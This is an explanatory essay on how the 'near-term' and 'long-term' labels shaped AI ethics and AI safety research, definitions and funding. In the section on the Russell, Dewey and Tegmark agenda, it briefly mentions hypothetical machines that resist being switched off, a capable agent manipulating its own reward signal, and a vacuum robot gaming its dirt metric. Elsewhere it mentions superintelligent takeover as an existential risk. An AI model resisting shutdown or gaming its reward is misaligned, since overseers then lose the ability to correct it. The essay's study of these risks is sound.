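# Did "near-term" and "long-term" labels distort AI research priorities and funding?

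## What the labels "near-term" and "long-term" meant, and what would count as distortion

From about 2015, people who studied the risks and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly divided problems by when they were expected to arise. "Near-term" or "short-term" problems were those that existing systems already caused or soon would, such as invasions of privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars. "Long-term" problems were those expected from much more capable machines, such as how to keep control of a system that outthinks humans in almost every field, or how such systems would affect the balance of power between states. The labels soon also referred to two groups of researchers, with separate conferences and largely separate donors. Several writers have argued since 2018 that this division did harm by setting natural colleagues against one another and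 leaving some problems with hardly anyone to study them.

### Two labels, two communities

The labels never had fixed definitions, and Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) collected those in use in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. A 2017 guide by Miles Brundage for people entering AI policy defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or far more, "when AI is much more advanced than it is today". The first definition depends on the date and the second on AI's capability, so a much more advanced system that arrived within three years would raise "long-term" issues almost at once. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also used certainty to distinguish the two, contrasting immediate challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, with less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman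 abilities. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that the two labels combined four separate dimensions.

The people described as near-term came to form the AI ethics community, which is concerned mainly with harms from deployed systems, including problems with fairness, accountability and privacy. The long-term label referred to the AI safety community, which works mainly on making AI systems, especially very capable ones, controllable and aligned with human intentions.

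The labels "near-term" and "long-term" never closely matched what people now call AI ethics and AI safety. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". His presentists included most working AI researchers, many of whom took no professional interest in social effects, and his futurists included people who mainly wanted to build a machine of human-level intelligence. According to a summary of their work in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas accepted that the communities had real disagreements but denied that these fall into clear near-term and long-term camps. The scope of "safety" is also uncertain. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, considered the simple view that any project to prevent or reduce harm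 from AI is safety research, which would include most work on bias, and argued that this view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk.

### How the split came about

The worry behind the long-term label is nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intellect. Baum traces the futurist side to Good and other early researchers, and the presentist side to the disappointment that followed, when human-level machines failed to appear and most of the field turned to narrow applications. Researchers who talked about the distant future then risked their reputations.

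Interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task, continued outside the mainstream. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 to speed up the development of AGI, and in 2005 the institute turned to AGI's dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* reported on the institute's recent conference in Puerto Rico with leading AI researchers and announced a $10 million gift from Elon Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, started a programme on AI risk in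 2016.

Fairness research developed in the same years from a different worry. In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop called *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. Its organisers were responding to a White House review of "big data", which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even where nobody intended it. They asked, among other things, which formal properties make a classifier fair and how to test whether it complies with a policy. Such workshops led to a full conference, now ACM FAccT, whose organisers expected more than 450 people at the first meeting in New York in February 2018. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 224 papers from the conference's first four years and found that fairness and machine learning dominated every other topic, leaving less attention for policy and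 governance.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise dates the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s, when companies and governments were putting AI to use. Causes are hard to trace because the labels and the fields are about the same age, so there is no earlier period in which two mature communities worked side by side without the labels.

The quarrel had begun by 2015, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of advanced AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. In 2016, Kate Crawford of Microsoft called such fears a distraction from discrimination by systems already in use. The quarrel became a public fight in 2022 and 2023. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund put large sums into AI safety in 2022, as Ahmed and colleagues recount in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. That November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently moved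 into safety research, told an audience in Texas that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) thought the remark exaggerated but uncomfortably close to the truth.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's harms and thought the letter gave speculative risks too much attention. Then Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google with a warning about advanced AI. Prominent figures in AI ethics asked why he had kept quiet when the company pushed out Timnit Gebru over a paper on large language models, an episode that Campos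 and Schiff count among those that hardened the split. By August, Sætra and Danaher (2023) could describe the whole dispute using the time labels in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* and expect readers to recognise it.

### Three meanings of "long-term"

In ordinary use, "long-term" can mean a late arrival date, long-lasting consequences, or a moral view about the future. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

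An arrival date, which the field calls a timeline, is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. These estimates can change quickly. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published what Häggström calls the most ambitious analysis of its day. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution's, was about three decades away. Häggström writes that by mid-2024 many timelines had shrunk to less than ten years. He proposed dropping the terms "near-term" and "long-term" because they were now likely to cause confusion.

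AI does not have to be advanced to have long-lasting consequences. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices perpetuated by current algorithms could irreversibly worsen inequality, and whether data-hungry applications are permanently changing what people expect of privacy. Both questions concern current systems and the distant future. Laufer and colleagues used "long-term impact" as a heading when they sorted the fairness conference's papers, so the phrase is not used only by researchers concerned with advanced AI.

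Longtermism is the moral view that improving the far future is a key priority. It implies nothing about when advanced AI will arrive. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in 2017, when the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were already common. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) used an example to distinguish longtermism from concern about existential risk. In his example, a donor can either save one billion people from poverty for certain or buy a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death and only people now alive count, the options are equal, because each is equivalent to saving 100 million lives (one billion × 0.1 and ten billion × 0.01). A longtermist prefers to prevent the war because it would also stop all later generations from existing.

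Alexander thought that such choices seldom come up in practice. Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052, so anyone under about fifty had reason to worry about it for their own sake, whatever their views on the far future. MacAskill, replying to him, called this agreement fragile. If AI progress slowed, people drawn to the subject by fear for their own lives might leave it, while a longtermist would look for the next best way to protect the future. The label "long-term" hides that difference, and it also misdescribes anyone who expects dangerous AI within ten years and cares mostly about people now living. The confusion persists in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, which still sorts risks into current, short-term, mid-term and long-term, and whose subtitle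 groups AGI with "Longtermist Abstractions" as things to turn away from.

### What distortion is, and how a label could cause it

A label distorts priorities when it causes people or institutions to set different priorities from those that their own values and the information they had at the time would have supported. By this standard, a foundation that cares only about people alive today can ignore the far future without distortion, even if longtermists disagree with its values.

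Hindsight is therefore a poor test of distortion. Suppose a foundation read Cotra's forecast in 2020, believed it, and gave most of its money to present-harm work (research or advocacy on harms that deployed systems already cause) because transformative AI was probably thirty years away. That choice may look bad now, but the foundation based it on a respectable forecast. Now suppose instead that the foundation filed transformative AI under "long-term" and never considered the one-in-ten chance that it would arrive by 2031, though it would have paid to reduce that risk had it thought about it. In that case the label distorted the decision by replacing a wide range of dates with a single distant one. A label may also lead a funder to go against its own evidence and support a field that later turns out to matter, in which case the distortion will look like foresight.

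The labels distort priorities most directly when they lead people to place a problem in the wrong period. If a problem that will arrive with the next generation of systems is called "long-term", people may start work on it too late. People who care about the far future may overlook a lasting injustice such as predictive policing because it is called "near-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone also suspected that people neglected problems five to ten years away because neither label covered them.

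Critics on both sides talk most about crowding out, in which money, staff or attention goes to one kind of work when it would otherwise have gone to the other. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) granted some conflict over media coverage but judged the drain of talent negligible. For funding she saw "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", since the donors behind work on advanced AI would hardly have funded anything unrelated to it. Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute and gave no figures, so this is an informed insider's impression from a time when the safety field was very small. Häggström later made the more general point that when two neighbouring fields draw on a fixed pool of resources, whatever one gains the other loses, but the pool can grow if attention to one makes people take the whole subject more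 seriously, and the other may then end up with more. Theory alone does not settle which case holds.

A label can also separate people who ought to work together. Krakovna named interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) as problems that matter for both present and future systems. If two groups study them under different names and in different venues, one may spend years rediscovering what the other knows. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe this danger in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that a large share of collaborations in a network of more than 6,000 papers were between people in the same group.

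### Rival explanations, and what evidence can exclude

Two fields could separate, and one could get more funding than the other, even without the labels. Differences in values alone might cause this. Someone who believes that society should help the worst-off first will probably work on algorithmic bias whatever the subject is called, and Krakovna thought that people who care most about the long-term future were likewise drawn to superintelligence. Differences in forecasts might also cause it, because preparing for powerful AI is far more urgent to someone who expects it in five years than to someone who expects it in fifty.

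The two sides had different donors from the beginning. Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for much of the early work on advanced AI, while the first fairness conference had grants from the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook, among others. Training and working habits also differed. Fairness research drew on computer science, law and the social sciences. The futurist side attracted a disproportionate number of philosophers and cosmologists, by Baum's account, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities. Similar disputes can evidently arise without AI's particular history. Baum points to nanotechnology, where a mainstream majority wanted attention and funding for existing work at the expense of distant, transformative possibilities.

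These explanations partly depend on the labels, however. A student or donor who cares about the distant future may choose AI safety partly because people call it "long-term". The label would then have caused part of the difference in values or donors between the fields, and only the part that would have existed anyway is an alternative explanation.

The available kinds of evidence differ in what they can show about distortion. Agenda documents show how their authors sorted problems and what reasons they gave at the time, but not whether anyone would have chosen differently under other names. Grant records show who received how much and when. That is enough to test whether one field's money fell as the other's rose, but not to identify the grants a donor would have made without the label. Network data measure how far apart the communities are but don't explain why. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found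 that 95.4% of the papers they classified did not engage with the other field, and they say that the institutional and incentive divides need anthropological and sociological fieldwork. Experiments can isolate the effect of a label or message by assigning it at random, but they usually measure what volunteers say they would support and seldom how a foundation spends its budget.

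## Conceptual analyses of the distinction

Prunkl and Whittlestone collected other writers' definitions of "near-term" and "long-term" and examined the criterion behind each one. Paired definitions often used different criteria. Brundage defined the near term by date and the long term by capability. Edward Parson and colleagues, in a project at UCLA's law school, defined the near-term side by applications that were in use or close to it and the long-term side by existential risk, so their criterion changed from date to severity. A 2016 White House report referred to the "long-term concerns" of AGI as though the two expressions meant the same thing. The meaning of "long-term" had also broadened from worries about superintelligence to include anything with very lasting consequences, such as AI's effect on the balance of power between states.

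### Four dimensions under two labels

Underneath the definitions, Prunkl and Whittlestone found four questions on which researchers differ:

- **Capabilities:** does the work concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future?
- **Certainty:** does it deal with well-understood problems or speculative ones?
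- **Extremity:** does it deal with effects of every size or only with very large ones?

Each answer is a matter of degree. Capabilities and impacts both concern time and give two separate readings of "long-term". Certainty and extremity concern why someone picks a problem. These two also conflict, because working on the largest possible effects usually requires accepting speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this conflict might be the main cause of the division between the two communities.

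The labels work as well as they do because the four answers often go together. A problem that would arise only with very advanced AI tends to be uncertain, and people work on it mainly because its effects could be enormous. But a single label can cover people who agree on little else. Three "near-term" researchers might all work on current systems for different reasons. One thinks people now alive come first, another thinks advanced AI is impossible to predict, and a third thinks today's problems are as grave as any that will follow. Better forecasting methods, for example, would give the second researcher a reason to reconsider, but not the first.

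Prunkl and Whittlestone then drew a plot with capabilities on the horizontal axis and impacts on the vertical axis. They put the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, in the lower left corner, which represents the immediate effects of current systems. They put the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford along the top because it studied far-reaching effects of both modest and advanced systems. Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence covered much of the plot.

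Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the upper left was neglected. It covers the lasting effects of current systems, or of systems only somewhat better. Someone who treats the two labels as the only options will think of the lower left (immediate effects of current systems) and the upper right (lasting effects of far more advanced ones), and has no term for the upper left. The labels could plausibly have created a research gap this way, but Prunkl and Whittlestone did not count papers or grants to show that the gap existed, and both placed their own work in the upper left. They also raised their examples, entrenched inequality and changed expectations of privacy, only as questions. A longtermist who measures the future in centuries would want to know how a lending algorithm from 2020 could still matter in 2400, and might reasonably do no research in this area, while someone who considers thirty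 years a long time would find plenty to study.

### Four problems as they looked in 2020

The dimensions are easier to judge when applied to particular cases. The scores below are rough, and someone else might rate several of them a step higher or lower.

| Problem | Capabilities needed | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in lending | Systems already in use | Immediate, with some effects lasting years | High | Moderate per person, many people | Near-term |
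| Autonomous weapons | Partly available; reliable target selection was not | Immediate to several decades | Medium | High | Near-term |
| Loss of control | Far beyond any system of the time | Permanent, if it happened | Low | Highest | Long-term |
| Concentration of power | Current systems could start it; better ones would deepen it | Decades or longer | Medium | High | Either |

People often explain the distinction using bias in lending as a near-term issue and loss of control as a long-term one, and both fit their labels on every dimension. Autonomous weapons fit badly. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that they are usually listed as a near-term issue, but much of the debate is about whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian. Baum (2020) observed in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* that near-term AI could not do this adequately but somewhat later AI might.

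Concentration of power has no settled label. Prunkl and Whittlestone found AI's effect on power relations grouped with the long-term issues and tied to transformative AI. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* describes the concentration of power in technology companies as a process that AI was already driving and that could combine with bias and unemployment to lock in far worse global inequality. If a funder had one near-term programme and one long-term programme, both could have rejected the same proposal on this topic.

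### Etzioni's survey and Bostrom's argument

Labels can also lead people to respond to arguments that nobody made. In September 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published a reply in *MIT Technology Review* to Bostrom's argument that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited survey data indicating that experts did not expect such systems soon. According to Baum, he suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention.

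Two months later, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Its main steps are that people could one day build a machine far more capable than themselves, might give it goals that lead to disaster, and should therefore work out how to avoid this. An expert who expects the machine in 2090 can accept every step. Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that the two men really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anybody could usefully work on it yet. They thought the idea of two opposed camps had encouraged each to make assumptions about the other.

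Etzioni's evidence was still relevant. If a problem is a century away and a solution takes two years to find, waiting is sensible. But deciding whether to act now requires comparing the date with the time needed to prepare, and Etzioni's argument included no estimate of that time.

### Why a "long-term" problem may need work now

An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison can matter. Suppose the median forecast for some dangerous capability is 30 years away, with a 15% chance that it arrives within 10 years and a 32% chance within 20. The research needed to make it safe takes 10 years and, if finished in time, prevents 20% of the expected harm of 1,000 units.

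| Work begins | Work is finished | Chance that the problem arrives first | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 10 | 15% | 0.85 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 170 |
| In 10 years | Year 20 | 32% | 0.68 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 136 |
| In 20 years | Year 30 | 50% | 0.50 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 100 |

A planner who knows only the median will start in year 20 to finish just in time. By the definition of a median, that plan has an even chance of finishing too late. Starting now cuts that chance to 15%, the probability that the capability arrives within a decade, and prevents 70 more units of harm. The remaining risk is a reason to look for faster methods as well.

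The weak point is the assumption that research done today would be as useful as research done later. Future systems may be so different that early work is mostly wasted. If work begun now prevented only 10% of the harm instead of 20%, the first row would fall to 85 units and waiting 20 years would be better. With these numbers, early research is the better choice only if it is at least 59% as effective as research begun in 20 years (0.50 ÷ 0.85) and at least 80% as effective as research begun in 10 (0.68 ÷ 0.85). A funder who can afford a small programme now and a larger one later partly avoids the choice.

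The crux is whether anyone can make progress early. Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars made the point that nobody could "productively" work on a problem so remote. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, divided this worry into a technical version, in which future systems will not resemble present ones, and a political version, in which laws and institutions will have changed too much for today's policy work to apply. They doubted that many scholars held either view deeply and thought that current research might keep its value longer than people assumed. They had no survey to support this, and said that interviews or opinion polls would improve their map of the disagreements.

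The spread in the example is realistic, since Häggström describes Cotra's 2020 forecast as highly spread out. Open Philanthropy also reasoned from the probability of early arrival, not only from a median. A reader who sees only the label "long-term" on a proposal learns roughly where the median lies, but not how likely early arrival is, how much lead time the work needs, or whether starting now would be useful.

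### Motives behind the dates

If dates explain so little of the division between the camps, it must have another cause. Baum looked for one in the motivations of the people he called presentists and futurists. He drew on reading, observation and conversations with both sides, so his account is a well-informed sketch rather than a survey.

Besides the futurists who simply wanted to build a machine with general intelligence, Baum found others who started from ethics. They reasoned that if all lives count equally and most lives lie in the future, then whatever could redirect all of civilisation matters most, and advanced AI might do that. Forecasts hardly matter to these ethical futurists, since even a small chance of such AI centuries from now would deserve attention. They weighed work on it against work on nuclear war and climate change, not against work on present-day AI. Baum found it ironic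 that the principle of equality leads some people to fight racial bias in criminal sentencing and others to pass over it in favour of the far future.

Most presentists worked on near-term systems because they could build and test them and considered speculation unscientific. Others cared a great deal about society and focused on existing systems.

Baum therefore proposed a different division, between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. A fairness researcher and a researcher on the control of superintelligence would then be allies who could work together to make social responsibility a norm in computer science, find technical methods that make any AI more beneficial, and press for better policy. He advised that they should often lead with near-term AI, since it interested more researchers and officials.

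Baum's distinction is more accurate than the time labels, which put a machine-learning engineer with no interest in social effects in the same camp as a critic of predictive policing. But it does not determine how funding should be divided. Baum accepted that societalists would keep disagreeing about which effects deserve attention, and called this normal ethical and political debate. His analysis also counts against a strong claim that the labels distorted priorities, because the ethical futurists he describes would have neglected bias in sentencing whatever it was called.

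Prunkl and Whittlestone also separated normative disagreements, about whose interests come first, from empirical ones, such as how badly a loss of privacy will damage society and how well anyone can influence distant events. Evidence can in principle shift an empirical disagreement, but a label that combines both kinds makes it harder to see when evidence would help.

### Links between present and future harms

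Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had already objected to treating near-term and long-term problems as unconnected. They argued that people concerned with the long term should pay attention to current issues, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes. They also argued that people concerned with the short term could use the forecasting and contingency planning that the long-term group had developed.

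Baum's 2020 paper clarifies how the first of these links might work. Some actions improve both current AI and the present conversation about future AI. For example, getting computer scientists and policymakers to talk to each other builds a habit that is useful whatever the subject. Other actions improve current AI and later AI as well, because a safety technique or a regulator may last for decades. Baum gave the example of a safety paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who framed it around near-term systems although Amodei considered the work relevant to long-term AI too.

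Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, went further and argued that present harms might themselves grow into a catastrophe. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, where no single emission does much harm. She contrasts it with the usual "decisive" picture of existential risk, in which one sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, ends human civilisation or permanently cripples it. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be such a decisive moment.

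Kasirzadeh explains the mechanism using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. In her account, a disturbance starts small, perhaps as an error in one AI model, and spreads to other systems that depend on that model's output. Feedback then enlarges it, as when a government extends surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Past a certain threshold, the whole system abruptly changes state. Disturbances can spread this way between the economy, politics and the military.

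Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and trust erosion, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, forged images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals attack power grids through networks of hijacked household devices, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems begins as one that the AI ethics community would consider part of its field.

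If Kasirzadeh is right, the extremity score for surveillance or manipulation in 2020 should have been much higher, and a donor interested only in extinction would have had reason to fund some work on present harms. It is hard to say how much, because a story can show that a path is conceivable but not how probable it is, and she left it to other work to locate the critical thresholds. She also noted that not every social harm has existential implications. Her argument is therefore of little help to someone who seeks funding for fair lending because unfair lending is wrong. It would help them win over donors concerned with extinction only if unfair lending could help to bring down civilisation.

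### The case for a middle period

Other writers tried to repair the scheme by adding a third term. The Cambridge researchers proposed looking 5 to 15 years ahead. Work on immediate problems, they argued, tends to follow scandals. Algorithmic bias and data privacy were widely recognized as serious ethical problems only after racial bias was found in software for rating parole candidates and DeepMind was involved in a data breach with a London hospital. Work on human-level AI, meanwhile, is too abstract to guide decisions about the systems companies are building now. Both problems reflect the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that nobody can foresee a technology's effects early on, and that by the time the effects are clear it is often too late to change them. The period in between may be a "sweet spot", near enough to extrapolate from current trends and far enough away to change.

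In his 2020 paper, Baum turned the idea into a hypothesis that some intermediate period matters to both presentists and futurists. Presentists could accept it because it is close enough to study, and futurists because it leads up to and shapes the AI they care about. He acknowledged that the period might instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for futurists. He reasoned about what each perspective ought to value without asking anyone who held it, so whether actual presentists and futurists would agree that the period matters remained an open question.

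Baum's attempt to define the period also shows why these labels are hard to fix. He listed six things that "near", "medium" and "long" could measure: calendar date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. He then defined near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built, and long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. These definitions followed common usage and, like the older ones, mixed two scales. Baum himself recognized the awkward results. The American B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s and is due to fly into the 2050s, so an algorithm installed in one today could be "near-term AI" for another thirty years. If the earliest estimates from surveys of AI researchers were right, "long-term AI" could arrive within 25 years.

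Parson and colleagues had instead defined the middle term by impact, as covering AI in much wider use than today's but still largely under human control. That definition is more useful to a lawmaker because it describes a condition of society rather than a date. Baum questioned it because near-term AI is arguably in very wide use already and long-term AI need not escape control.

### Cooperation without agreement

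Stix and Maas focused more on what people could do together without better definitions than on improving the definitions. They worried that a perceived division could become self-fulfilling. If officials keep hearing that AI experts form two hostile camps, they may start to treat both as interest groups and discount what either says.

Stix and Maas took their evidence from other technologies. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced a complicated field to a caricature and, they suggest, deprived it of a chance to influence policy. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on shared standards for work with recombinant DNA. Natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete aims in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. Three cases are too few to establish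 that unity made the difference, and labels like "near-term" and "long-term" did not cause division in any of them. Stix and Maas said it was too early to see how the split had affected AI policy.

Stix and Maas took their remedy from constitutional law, where an "incompletely theorized agreement" lets people agree on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one example. Such agreements suit cases where the theoretical dispute will not end soon and the practical need is urgent. Stix and Maas suggested four subjects on which the AI camps could reach one: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, international rules on military AI, protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation, and limits on technology that lets authorities steer what citizens see and think. Both sides could support the last of these even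 if one feared manipulation by companies today and the other feared a future regime that uses AI to lock in its values permanently.

Stix and Maas describe several drawbacks of these agreements. An agreement that leaves out the reasons can break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It may end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also settle on phrases such as "responsible AI" that commit no one to anything, so Stix and Maas wanted any agreement tied to a specific measure.

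Sætra and Danaher looked instead to ordinary risk management. A company plots each risk on a grid by its likelihood and impact, not its date, then decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Their example is a chemical producer that must prevent spills this year and also prepare for the day when its carbon-heavy business is no longer viable. Different executives might raise these two concerns, and a competent board would plan for both. They acknowledged that this approach would not satisfy everyone, because some critics regard the measurement of risk as political in itself, or suspect those who talk of extinction of having other aims, and so have little reason to assess risks together.

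### Words that belittle and words that flatter

Some objections to the labels concern their tone as much as their accuracy. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, pointed out that "near-term" is a poor name for bias and inequality, which will persist for the foreseeable future. The label can also belittle people who work on these problems by implying that they are short-sighted. "Long-term" is probably inaccurate too, since failures to control AI may do serious harm within a decade. It also lets people who apply it to themselves sound far-sighted.

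Tone could affect priorities in a way that inaccuracy alone would not. A young researcher may choose the field that sounds wise, and a critic who feels insulted is less likely to read the other side's papers. Bristow and colleagues give no measurements of either effect. They cite political science research on "sorting", in which people's opinions bundle together until each person belongs wholly to one camp. A less sorted community has more people who belong partly to both camps and who can make one group's worries credible to the other.

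The replacement names also have faults. "Ethics", they observe, implies that concern for future people is not an ethical view. "Safety", if it refers only to extinction, implies that people are not unsafe when a biased police system misidentifies them. "Alignment" can be a euphemism when a machine wrongly refuses people jobs. New names would remove the false implication about timing, but people would still disagree over whose concerns sound serious.

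### The case for keeping the labels

Critics of the labels have made much of the case for them. Prunkl and Whittlestone granted that researchers need some way to divide such a broad field so they can explain their work, find collaborators and notice gaps. Dividing it by sector or academic discipline is possible but does not show what a group considers most important. The two labels convey this more quickly than four sliding scales, which take a paragraph. For example, Loi and colleagues told readers in one sentence that AlgorithmWatch takes risks in every period seriously.

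The labels also reflect real differences between two groups. Bristow and colleagues called the division a false binary, yet they listed substantial differences between the two sides. One side thinks that uncontrollable AI will eventually be possible if technology keeps advancing, and the other gives it a negligible chance in the foreseeable future. The first tends towards utilitarian reasoning about the greatest number, and the second towards the claims of those who carry the heaviest burdens. Häggström, who wanted to abandon the time labels, still found it "sometimes convenient" to distinguish AI ethics from AI safety, because researchers do divide their labour that way. This supports having two names more than it supports using "near-term" and "long-term" as those names.

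Labels can also draw attention to neglected work. In the field Baum describes, most researchers avoided advanced AI partly because it was not respectable. Once "long-term" problems had a name, a funder could look for people working on them and find almost nobody. The proposals for a medium term relied on labels in the same way, since a gap in the middle is visible only after someone has named the two ends. The labels may also have helped create that gap.

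Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers who use "near-term" and "long-term" to specify whether they mean advanced capabilities or lasting impacts, and to state the beliefs behind their choice of problem. They did not ask anyone to stop using the terms. They praised Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for openly stating that it focused on extreme risks from advanced AI, but wished it had explained why.

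## How research agendas of 2015 to 2021 sorted problems by time

Between 2015 and 2021, researchers, officials and campaigners published agendas for work on AI's risks and social effects. An early one that used time labels, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. It grew out of the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and first appeared in *AI Magazine* that year. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it.

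### Four problems in both periods

The short-term part began with economics, including which jobs machines would take over first and how to support people who lost theirs. Law and ethics came next, with questions about liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. The last group was computer science, where Russell and colleagues listed four problems:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal specification.
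- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing unwanted.
- **Security:** preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** keeping meaningful human control once the system is running.

The long-term part uses the same four headings, so the time labels split each problem in two. Short-term control research would study how an automated car hands over to its driver, while long-term control research would study machines that resist being switched off because a machine that is off cannot finish its task. Verification covered systems such as self-driving cars in the short term and systems that rewrite themselves in the long term, where Gödel's incompleteness theorem stops a formal system from proving in the obvious way that an equally powerful successor reasons correctly.

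The short-term and long-term parts of validity are harder to tell apart. The short-term example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly empties its container and cleans up the same dirt. The long-term example is a very capable agent that manipulates its own reward signal. Both machines score well on a measure that doesn't capture what their designers wanted, and they differ mainly in how much damage they could do.

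Russell and colleagues did not use "long-term" to mean that the research could wait. They justified it by the probability of human-level AI rather than by a date, arguing that a "non-negligible" chance of building it was enough to warrant a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire is enough to warrant home insurance. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

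The division did affect which disciplines the agenda listed for work on advanced AI. Economics, law and ethics appear only in the short-term part, although machines that outperform people at most cognitive tasks would presumably disrupt wages and courts far more than self-driving cars would. The label may not explain this omission. Russell and colleagues offered their topics as examples rather than a full list, and they may have known the technical questions best because they were a computer scientist, a researcher on superintelligence and a physicist.

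Neither part of the agenda covers discrimination by algorithms, although researchers had already held a workshop on it at NeurIPS in 2014. The agenda's closest remark is that inequality caused by automation might follow lines of race, class and gender.

### Research for machines nobody could yet build

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concentrated on machines smarter than people. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, accepted that such machines were probably decades away. They chose problems by four tests that had little to do with dates: researchers could make progress immediately, few others were working on the problem, the results would help with safety specifically, and leaving the work to future AI systems would be unsafe. They expected the results to be useful whether the machines came "in ten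 years or in one hundred years".

Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out of their agenda because they thought enough people were already studying it. Russell and colleagues had listed it first in both periods.

Their expectations about the future influenced their methods more than their choice of period. Nobody knew how a smarter-than-human machine would work, so they could not test one and turned to mathematics. They compared their task with the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a machine follows every possible sequence of moves and works back from the results. No computer could search the whole tree of moves, but the idea made clear what a practical chess program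 was approximating.

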